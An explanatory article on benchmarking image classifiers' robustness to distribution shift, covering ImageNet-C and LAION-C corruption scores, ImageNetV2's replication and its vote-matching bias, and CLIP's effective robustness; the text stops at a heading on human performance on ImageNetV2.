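# Measuring robustness with ImageNet-derived test sets and effective robustness

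## What ImageNet accuracy measures and why new test sets were built

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of the object in it. Through the 2010s researchers compared classifiers mainly by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs with a yearly competition. Accuracy rose quickly, and in 2015 one team reported that its neural network had beaten human performance on the ImageNet test. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that later studies still kept finding simple mistakes, and that on new tests of the same skill the models often scored well below both their ImageNet accuracy and human accuracy.

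Robustness is how much of its accuracy a classifier keeps when the images change. Measuring it requires new test images and a way to distinguish robustness from general accuracy, since a more accurate classifier tends to do better on any images.

### The ImageNet task

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version of the data that researchers have used since 2012. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class) and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). It also has 100,000 test images, but the organisers keep the labels secret, and most papers report results on the validation set.

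The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. The organisers chose them so that no class contains another, so there are classes for 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" class. To label every image correctly, a classifier has to tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier.

The organisers used several search engines to find images for each class name and its synonyms, in English and other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then voted on whether each image showed the object. Both the training and validation images came from this procedure.

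Each image has a single label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, but a classifier that answers "apple" counts as wrong. The competition reduced this problem by accepting an answer if the label was among the model's five guesses (top-5 accuracy). Robustness research mostly uses top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess. Below, "ImageNet accuracy" means the share of the 50,000 validation images for which a model's first guess matches the label. A model with 80% ImageNet accuracy gets 40,000 of them right, while random guessing would get about 50.

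The labels are mostly correct. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. Other researchers later re-examined the validation set and produced ImageNet-ReaL. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports that this version allows several labels per image and corrects some of the original labels. ImageNet-ReaL keeps the same images, so it does not test robustness in the sense used here.

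### Why a high score may not carry over to other pictures

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) explains the standard interpretation of a validation-set score, which comes from sampling theory. Researchers treat the test set S as a random sample from an endless supply of labelled pictures, D. D represents the whole collection process, including the search engines, the queries, the years in which people uploaded the photographs, and the habits of the workers who voted. L(D) is the share of pictures from D that a model gets wrong, and L(S) is the share it gets wrong in the test set. Nobody can compute L(D), so researchers use L(S) in its place.

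As an estimate of L(D) this works well. For a test set of 10,000 images, chance moves the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point either way (at 95% confidence), and with 50,000 images the margin is smaller still. The trouble is that the estimate is only about D. Suppose someone collects a second test set S′ by a different process D′. The difference between the two error rates then splits into three parts:

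L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Recht and colleagues call L(S) − L(D) the adaptivity gap. Researchers have tuned their models against the same validation images for years, so scores on those images may overstate the models' accuracy. L(D′) − L(S′) is random sampling error in the new test set. The middle term, L(D) − L(D′), is the distribution gap, the part caused by a difference in the kind of images. The original test set can't be used to estimate the size of this gap, even with another million images from the same source.

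There is good reason to expect that gap to be large. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of tortoises and sea turtles. A person tells them apart by the shell and the feet. But people usually photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier could do nearly as well by checking for water. Test photographs from the same search engines follow the same pattern, so both methods score about the same. A photograph of a sea turtle on a beach would separate the two methods, because checking for water would give the wrong answer.

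ImageNet models do seem to rely on such cues. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe networks that associate snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They noticed these associations while reviewing tens of thousands of images selected because a model had misclassified them, so the examples are good evidence that the associations exist but not of how common they are.

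The same paper gives a rough idea of how alike ImageNet's own validation and test sets are. It uses the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images as encoded by a neural network and is zero when they match perfectly. The distance is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and 50.40 between the validation set and the paper's own collection of difficult photographs.

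### Natural and synthetic shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on a test set drawn in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set drawn or made in some other way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into natural shifts, which use only unmodified images, and synthetic shifts, which alter existing images to test robustness. It makes sense to count images from a 3D renderer or a generative model as synthetic too, since they have to be made for the test.

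In a synthetic shift, a program alters existing images. For example, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) adds randomly generated fog, at any of five strengths, to a validation photograph of a lighthouse, leaving the lighthouse, the framing and the label unchanged.

ImageNet's creators told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) instead searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and had workers pick out the results that really showed a lighthouse. The change from ImageNet's photos to these images is a natural shift. The term can mislead, because fog is more natural than a cartoon, but "natural" here means that nobody altered the image file for the test.

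Synthetic shifts are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and by how much, and can compare each altered image with its original. Natural shifts are closer to what a classifier will encounter in use, but new photographs may differ from the old ones in camera, place, year and composition all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference lowered accuracy.

By 2020, researchers already disagreed about whether tests on synthetic shifts could substitute for tests on natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. But Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues found that training on artificially distorted images helped models with cartoons, paintings and real blurry photographs.

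Either kind of shift is a fair test only if people can still recognise the object. If fog completely hides a lighthouse, a wrong answer is not evidence that the classifier lacks robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore focus on natural test sets whose labels humans have thoroughly reviewed.

### Reading the scatter plot

Papers in this field nearly always present results as a scatter plot with one dot per model. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on ImageNet, and the vertical axis shows accuracy on the shifted test set. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal, and a dot's vertical distance below it is the number of percentage points the model lost under the shift.

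Recht and colleagues supply some real dots. In 2019 they scored models on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that they had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Distance below the diagonal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

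All three dots lie below the diagonal, very nearly on another straight line. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted 78 standard models, meaning classifiers trained only on the ImageNet training set with no method meant to raise robustness.

This second line matters as much as the diagonal. PNASNet beats AlexNet by 28.2 points on the new photographs, but it also beats AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old ones, so it is mostly a better classifier overall. To credit a model with robustness of its own, one would want its dot to be clearly above the line that the standard models form. Researchers call the height above that line effective robustness.

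Models on the diagonal are equally accurate on both test sets, but not necessarily highly accurate. A model that guessed at random would also sit on the diagonal, in the bottom left corner. The comparison is valid only if both axes cover the same classes. Several of the shifted test sets contain 200 classes or fewer, so for those the horizontal axis has to show accuracy on ImageNet images from the same classes.

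### How a CLIP-style model classifies without training on the labels

A standard model has 1,000 outputs, one per ImageNet class, and learns them from labelled examples. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, instead uses two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for text. The researchers trained the pair on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image–text pairs and adjusts the networks so that the vectors of true pairs point in similar directions and the vectors of mismatched pairs do not. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

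None of this involves ImageNet's labels. To use the result as a classifier all the same, one proceeds as follows.

1. Run the picture through the image encoder to get its vector.
2. Write a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a lighthouse.", and run each sentence through the text encoder.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each sentence's vector.
4. Choose the class whose sentence is closest.

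Suppose the picture is the Flickr cartoon and there are only three classes. The similarities in this table are invented:

| Sentence | Cosine similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a lighthouse. | 0.27 | 88% |
| A photo of a candle. | 0.25 | 12% |
| A photo of a strawberry. | 0.22 | under 1% |

The model predicts "lighthouse". To get the probabilities, CLIP multiplies each similarity by a scaling factor learned in training (taken as 100 here), raises *e* to the result, and divides by the sum of these exponentials over the three classes. This does not change the ranking. The procedure for ImageNet is the same with a thousand classes, and the sentence vectors need to be computed only once because they do not depend on the picture.

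In 2021 the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet with zero-shot classification, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used model, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

A model's zero-shot accuracy depends on the wording of the sentences. ImageNet has one class for the construction crane and another for the bird, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by putting the class name into the template "A photo of a …" instead of using the name alone, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates.

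A "zero-shot" model did not train on the task's labels, but it may have seen pictures like those in the test. Radford and colleagues gathered their training data by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, and they made sure that the list included every entry in WordNet, the source of ImageNet's class names.

The horizontal axis of the scatter plot shows in-distribution accuracy for standard models but not for CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet. For CLIP, both axes show accuracy on images from outside its training distribution. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models sit far above the standard models' line, but how to interpret that gap depends partly on how one accounts for this difference in training data.

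### The main test sets

Much of the evidence comes from six test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet as a set of crowdsourced photographs of objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch by collecting sketch-like images for the same classes as ImageNet's validation set.

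| Test set | Year | Kind of shift | What differs from ImageNet's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 2019 | Synthetic | Validation images with added noise, blur, weather or digital damage |
| ImageNetV2 | 2019 | Natural | New photographs, collected by ImageNet's own procedure |
| ObjectNet | 2019 | Natural | Objects against varied backgrounds, at varied rotations and from varied viewpoints |
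| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | Natural | Sketch-like images in place of photographs |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | Natural | Unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 models got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | Natural | Paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and other renditions |

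## Test sets of corrupted images, from ImageNet-C to LAION-C

ImageNet-C is the only one of these six test sets that needed no new pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each of 15 kinds of damage and ran each program on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at five strengths, which they call severities. This produced 75 damaged copies of each image, or 3.75 million in total.

The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather and four of digital damage. Most imitate something that happens to real photographs. For instance, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and motion blur when the camera moves quickly. Where possible, the programs vary the damage at random, so no two images get the same fog. But the fog is a flat pattern laid over the picture. Making it thicken with distance would require the scene's 3D geometry.

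Models should not be trained on the test's 15 corruptions, but they may be trained on other distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per family, for tuning methods before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changed colour saturation.

### Corruption error

The standard score uses error rates instead of accuracies. Write E(s,c) for a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

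CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [E_AlexNet(1,c) + … + E_AlexNet(5,c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A hypothetical model has an error rate of 20% on clean images and of 26, 32, 38, 46 and 58% at the five severities of fog. Its five fog error rates add up to 200. AlexNet's error rate in fog averages 81.9% over the same severities, which adds up to 409.5. The model's CE for fog is therefore 200/409.5, or 48.8%.

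Relative CE counts only the errors that the corruption adds. It subtracts each model's clean error rate at each severity. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, so the relative CE for fog is (200 − 5 × 20)/(409.5 − 5 × 43.5) = 100/192, or 52.1%.

The table does the same for all 15 corruptions, using AlexNet's real errors and invented errors for the model, each averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | Invented model's error (%) | CE (%) | Relative CE (%) |
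|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 50 | 56.4 | 66.5 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 52 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 54 | 58.5 | 69.7 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 55 | 67.1 | 90.9 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 65 | 78.7 | 115.1 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 50 | 63.6 | 85.5 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 55 | 68.9 | 96.4 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 52 | 60.0 | 74.1 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 48 | 58.0 | 71.4 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 40 | 48.8 | 52.1 |
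| Brightness | 56.5 | 26 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 44 | 51.6 | 57.4 |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6 | 45 | 69.7 | 118.5 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 42 | 58.5 | 77.7 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 38 | 62.6 | 104.7 |
| **Mean** | 78.9 | 47.7 | **60.4** | **79.7** |

Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a common scale, but it also makes one old network's errors determine how much each corruption counts in every later model's score. One percentage point of error on brightness moves the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness. The mCE is also easy to mistake for an error rate. The invented model has an mCE of 60.4% but gets 47.7% of the corrupted images wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE equal to the average error.

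Higher accuracy on clean images also tends to lower a model's mCE, which is why the relative version is useful. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, which looks like a large improvement on AlexNet, but its relative mCE is 105.0, meaning that corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Some designs did better. DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, yet its relative mCE was 92.8.

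The relative version also has problems. AlexNet loses only 17.2 points to JPEG compression, so the relative CE for that corruption has a small denominator. SqueezeNet's relative CE on JPEG is 229, which alone raises its average from about 110 to 117.9. Random guessing would also score close to a perfect zero, just as it lies on the diagonal of the scatter plot. Comparing a model with others of similar accuracy is safer.

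Published "ImageNet-C" scores often cover different corruptions, severities or numbers of images. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses only severity 5 and 5,000 images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 corruptions, apparently the standard 15 plus the four meant for tuning. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because corruption that strong often hides the object. File format can also matter, because the downloadable images are lightly compressed JPEGs. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) warn that corrupting images in memory instead can change the results, especially for fine-grained corruptions.

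### Training on corruptions that look like the test

Many methods for raising ImageNet-C scores use data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to add variety. Researchers usually exclude the 15 test corruptions from these alterations, but Mintun and colleagues showed that excluding them is not a strong enough precaution.

They trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the models had trained on. Models trained with colour changes did no better than an ordinary model, but those trained with geometric changes did much better. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and slightly shifted copies look like a blur when overlaid.

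To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues ran images through a trained network before and after a transformation t and averaged the change in the network's last hidden layer. This gives a vector f(t). The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption c is then

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖

where a runs over 100,000 random samples of the augmentation and f(c) is an average over random versions of the corruption. They take the minimum because a few similar training images are enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

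Across 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression, so the distance does not capture everything that affects error.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ ("ImageNet-C-bar") to test this. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They chose severities at which an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and settled the selection method before seeing how the augmentation methods performed.

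| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Gain over ordinary training, old test → new test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 → 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, keeps only about an eighth of its gain. AugMix, which combines several common image changes, keeps more than half. On ImageNet-C the two methods had looked equally good.

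Five other robust models, none of which relied mainly on augmentation, showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions, so these aren't simply harder. But ImageNet-C̄ is also a small sample of possible corruptions. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions as a dataset and holding some types out for a final test. They doubt that the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C can serve as that test, because those four are too similar to the other 15.

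### Training data that already contains the damage

Training images taken from the web may already include corruptions like ImageNet-C's, because many web pictures are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images for all four families of corruption. They argue that CLIP's higher scores on older tests may therefore come from a smaller difference between training and test images.

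Finding examples shows that such images are present, but not how much they raise a model's score. The large models that Li and colleagues tested averaged close to 60% accuracy or more on ImageNet-C, even as severity rose. Other web-trained models still do badly. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), plain CLIP is 55.0% accurate under changed brightness but 13.0% accurate under Gaussian noise, and it averages 25.7% over the 15 corruptions. *SwordBench* also finds that Gaussian noise clearly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 upwards. So web training has not made ImageNet-C easy for every model, though it does make a high score harder to interpret.

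### The six distortions of LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C, using distortions so artificial that even a web-scale dataset should contain few examples of them. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people could take the test too. They picked 273 validation images for each broad class and checked by hand that none showed an object from another class. They applied six distortions to each image at five levels, which produced 131,040 images.

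- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of a similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other ImageNet pictures.
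- **Luminance Checkerboard** makes the cells of a 14 × 14 grid alternately lighter and darker.

Besides the search of LAION-400M, Li and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that LAION-C images are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. Models score lower on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. The Fréchet Inception Distance, computed with a CLIP-trained encoder, is also larger between LAION and LAION-C (about 70) than between LAION and ImageNet-C (about 40).

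The distance is better evidence than the low scores, which could just mean that the pictures are hard to make out. At the highest level, Stickers and Geometric Shapes hide more than 90% of the object. A large distance shows that the two collections differ overall, but LAION could still contain some photo mosaics or glitch art, so it is fair to call the distortions rare in web data but too strong to call them absent.

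Li and colleagues also checked that the distorted images still hold enough information to be classified. They fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model on more than 336,000 images with these same distortions, and its accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines distortion rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. This result is only an upper limit, since the model was trained on the test distortions, but it shows that missing information alone does not explain the low scores.

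### People against models

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that take both text and images. They tested the latter two on a sample of 48,000 images, and each answer had to be one of the 16 class names. For comparison, 19 students sat in a dark cabin, saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students practised on other distortions first and earned a bonus for high accuracy.

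The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. EVA-G and EVA-02 are the two best models, and guessing would score 6.25%.

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
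| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| **Mean** | **67.5** | **66.8** | **54.1** | **50.2** | **55.2** | **47.0** |

Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift because people had far outperformed models on such tests a few years earlier. The lay summary of *LAION-C* is a little milder and describes the best models as "approaching or even beating" human performance.

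The models' lead comes entirely from the three distortions that cover the picture or change its lighting, on which EVA-02 averages 70.2% and the best human 46.5%. On the other three, Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, the best human averages 64.0% and EVA-02 63.3%. People beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. A test with a different mix of distortions could have put people ahead.

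The "best human" column combines the top scorers from different groups of about six people, because each participant saw at most two of the six distortions. Participants also had a time limit, while the vision models had trained on ImageNet, the source of the underlying pictures. The best human scores would probably be higher with more time or more participants.

A high score may not reflect recognition of the object, either. Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background when stickers hide nearly all of the object. They also suggest that the EVA models may handle covered objects better because their training includes masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures. This fits the Stickers results, where the four best of the 16 vision models with published scores were all trained this way. It does not fit the Geometric Shapes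 results, where two of those four, both versions of BEiT-v2, have the two lowest scores, under 12%. Still, the Stickers result looks much like the problem that Mintun and colleagues found with augmentation, where a distortion that is rare in the training images can still resemble something the training procedure does to them.

Models and people also tend to fail on different images. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency:

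κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right on 60% of images and a person on 50%. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%. If they agree on 65%, κ is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. κ would be 1 if they made mistakes on exactly the same images. The models in the study reach at most about 0.45, and earlier work found a similar range for older models.

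GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their LAION-C scores are a poor guide to how current systems would do. As of October 2026, there seem to be no published LAION-C scores for newer models. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still calls ImageNet-C a standard benchmark, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares 31 models with people on an older set of distorted images.

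## New photographs and drawings in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-C and LAION-C both start from ImageNet's validation photographs, so they don't measure how well a classifier recognizes the same objects in new pictures. How those new pictures are found or taken largely determines how hard the test is. The clearest example is ImageNetV2, which was intended to repeat ImageNet's collection process without changes, yet accuracy was still 11 to 14 points lower than on the original validation set.

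### Repeating ImageNet's procedure

Recht and colleagues chose to replicate the validation set rather than the training set. The validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, while the training images came from several search engines, so the original search for validation images was easier to repeat.

1. **Search.** For each class they searched Flickr for every WordNet synonym and downloaded up to 100 images. They wanted photographs from the year after July 2012, when ImageNet's own collection had ended, because ImageNet might already have used up the good pictures from earlier years. They sorted the results by upload date. Flickr's "relevance" order may depend on classifiers trained on ImageNet, which would favour pictures that such classifiers already recognise. Where a class came up short, they searched a second year, added words to the query or translated it. This gave 208,145 candidates.
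2. **Vote.** Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 images for one class and clicked on those that showed the object. At least ten workers saw each image. The share of workers who clicked on an image is its selection frequency. Each grid also included a few of ImageNet's validation images, so the old pictures got selection frequencies too.
3. **Remove near-duplicates.** They looked up each candidate's 30 nearest neighbours under three measures of similarity and checked the closest pairs by eye.
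4. **Match.** For each class they sorted the old images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If half of the old lighthouse pictures had a frequency of 0.8 or more, about five of the ten new ones came from that bin.
5. **Review.** They went through every image by hand, replaced the bad ones and started again, for 33 rounds. In one round about half of the great white sharks were statues or museum models. ImageNet has fewer of these, so they replaced some with live sharks.

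The result is 10,000 images, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. The matching had to be class by class because workers found some classes much easier than others. They picked out African elephants almost every time, but many took "nail" to mean a fingernail.

Despite this care, even the best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on ImageNet to 90% on ImageNetV2, a drop equal to about five years of progress in the ImageNet competition. The hand review did not cause the drop, since it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points.

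The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 was more likely caused by a difference in the images than by over-tuning to the old validation images, known as the adaptivity gap. Over-tuning should have made the newest models lose the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. Recht and colleagues also set aside five batches of training images, retrained ResNet-50 without each batch in turn and tested it on the batch left out. Its top-5 accuracy was 92.6% on every batch, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. They could not rule out that over-tuning had lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

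### Three versions with three levels of difficulty

To see how much the workers' votes mattered, Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates.

| Version | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change from ImageNet accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies as the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
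| Threshold0.7 | Any images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | The ten images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three versions of ImageNetV2 contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. This is about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks published since AlexNet, excluding a few small ones designed to match AlexNet. An "ImageNetV2 accuracy" is therefore ambiguous unless the version is named, though in most papers it refers to MatchedFrequency. For the same ResNet-50, *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022) lists 63.3% on MatchedFrequency and 78.1% on TopImages.

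Selection frequency clearly tracks difficulty, but it doesn't explain what makes a picture hard. Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, unusual poses and photo filters as possible causes. In the table, the old validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly lower than MatchedFrequency's 0.73. If the new images were as easy for the workers as the old ones, it is strange that every model did so much worse on them.

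### How noisy votes made the new set harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an explanation in the matching step. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would pick it. The errors are random and average out to zero over all images, but not over images chosen because of their estimates.

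An example with coins shows why. Suppose one pile contains only two-headed coins and another only fair ones, and someone wants to find coins in the second pile that match the first. They flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time. These coins have the same results as the two-headed ones, so it would take more flips to expose the difference.

The same thing happens with photographs. Suppose, as an invented example, that every image is either clear or unclear, and that a worker picks a clear image 90% of the time and an unclear one 60% of the time. ImageNet's images have already been selected once, so 800 of every 1,000 are clear, compared with 300 of every 1,000 raw Flickr results. Ten workers vote on each image, and we look at those that get exactly eight votes. A clear image has a 19.4% chance of getting eight votes, and an unclear one has a 12.1% chance.

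| Source | Clear images with eight votes | Unclear images with eight votes | Measured frequency | True average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 images) | 155 | 24 | 80% | 86% |
| Flickr (1,000 images) | 58 | 85 | 80% | 72% |

If an ImageNet picture and a Flickr picture both have eight votes, the ImageNet picture is usually a clear one that by chance got fewer votes than it normally would, while the Flickr picture is more often an unclear one that got more. Matching pictures by their votes therefore replaces clear images with unclear ones.

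If we match every vote count this way, the new set ends up with 61% clear images instead of 80%. A classifier that gets 85% of clear images right and 55% of unclear ones, wherever they come from, would score 79% on the old set and about 73% on the new one. That six-point drop comes entirely from matching the vote counts.

More votes reduce the problem but never remove it. Engstrom and colleagues worked out a simple case in which the true frequencies of the Flickr images follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, and those of ImageNet follow the same curve with α raised by one. After matching on n votes, the new set's distribution is a mixture of the two:

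p_new = n/(n + α + β) × p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × p_Flickr

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% (10/14) of the mixture comes from ImageNet's distribution and 29% from the distribution of unfiltered Flickr images. With 40 workers, the Flickr share falls to 9%.

To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image on all of ImageNetV2 and part of the validation set. The validation images averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, so the new set, which had seemed slightly easier, was harder for the workers. Both figures are well above the earlier 71% and 73%, probably because Engstrom and colleagues hired only workers with a good record and paid them more. Workers could not tell which set a picture came from, so better workers should have affected both sets about equally.

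The original votes show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. When they matched images on only half of the votes, those votes overstated the frequency by two or three points compared with the half they kept aside.

They then estimated how accurate the models would be if ImageNetV2 had the same true frequencies as ImageNet. The simplest method groups the new images by their number of votes, measures a model's accuracy in each group and reweights the groups to ImageNet's proportions. With 40 votes, this cuts the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but some bias remains because 40 votes are still noisy. The jackknife, a standard correction that recomputes the result with one vote left out at a time, reduces the drop to 4.6 points. Their preferred method fits smooth curves to the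 true frequencies and to the accuracy at each frequency, while allowing for noise in the votes. It gives a drop of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

The last figure depends on the choice of curves, although the estimate stayed similar with more or less flexible ones. It could also be too high. The calculation ignores that some workers click more readily than others, whatever the picture. ImageNet's images have also been selected by both the original workers and the new workers, who may have had a slightly different idea of each class, while the new images have been selected only by the new workers.

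The correction changes the explanation for the 11.7-point drop but leaves the models' scores on ImageNetV2 unchanged. About 8 of those points are lost because the ImageNetV2 pictures are less obvious examples of their classes. The correction also removes the newer models' small advantage. Each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.13 points on ImageNetV2 before the correction and about 1.01 after it. Over-tuning would push this figure below one, so there is still no sign of it.

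### How people do on ImageNetV2

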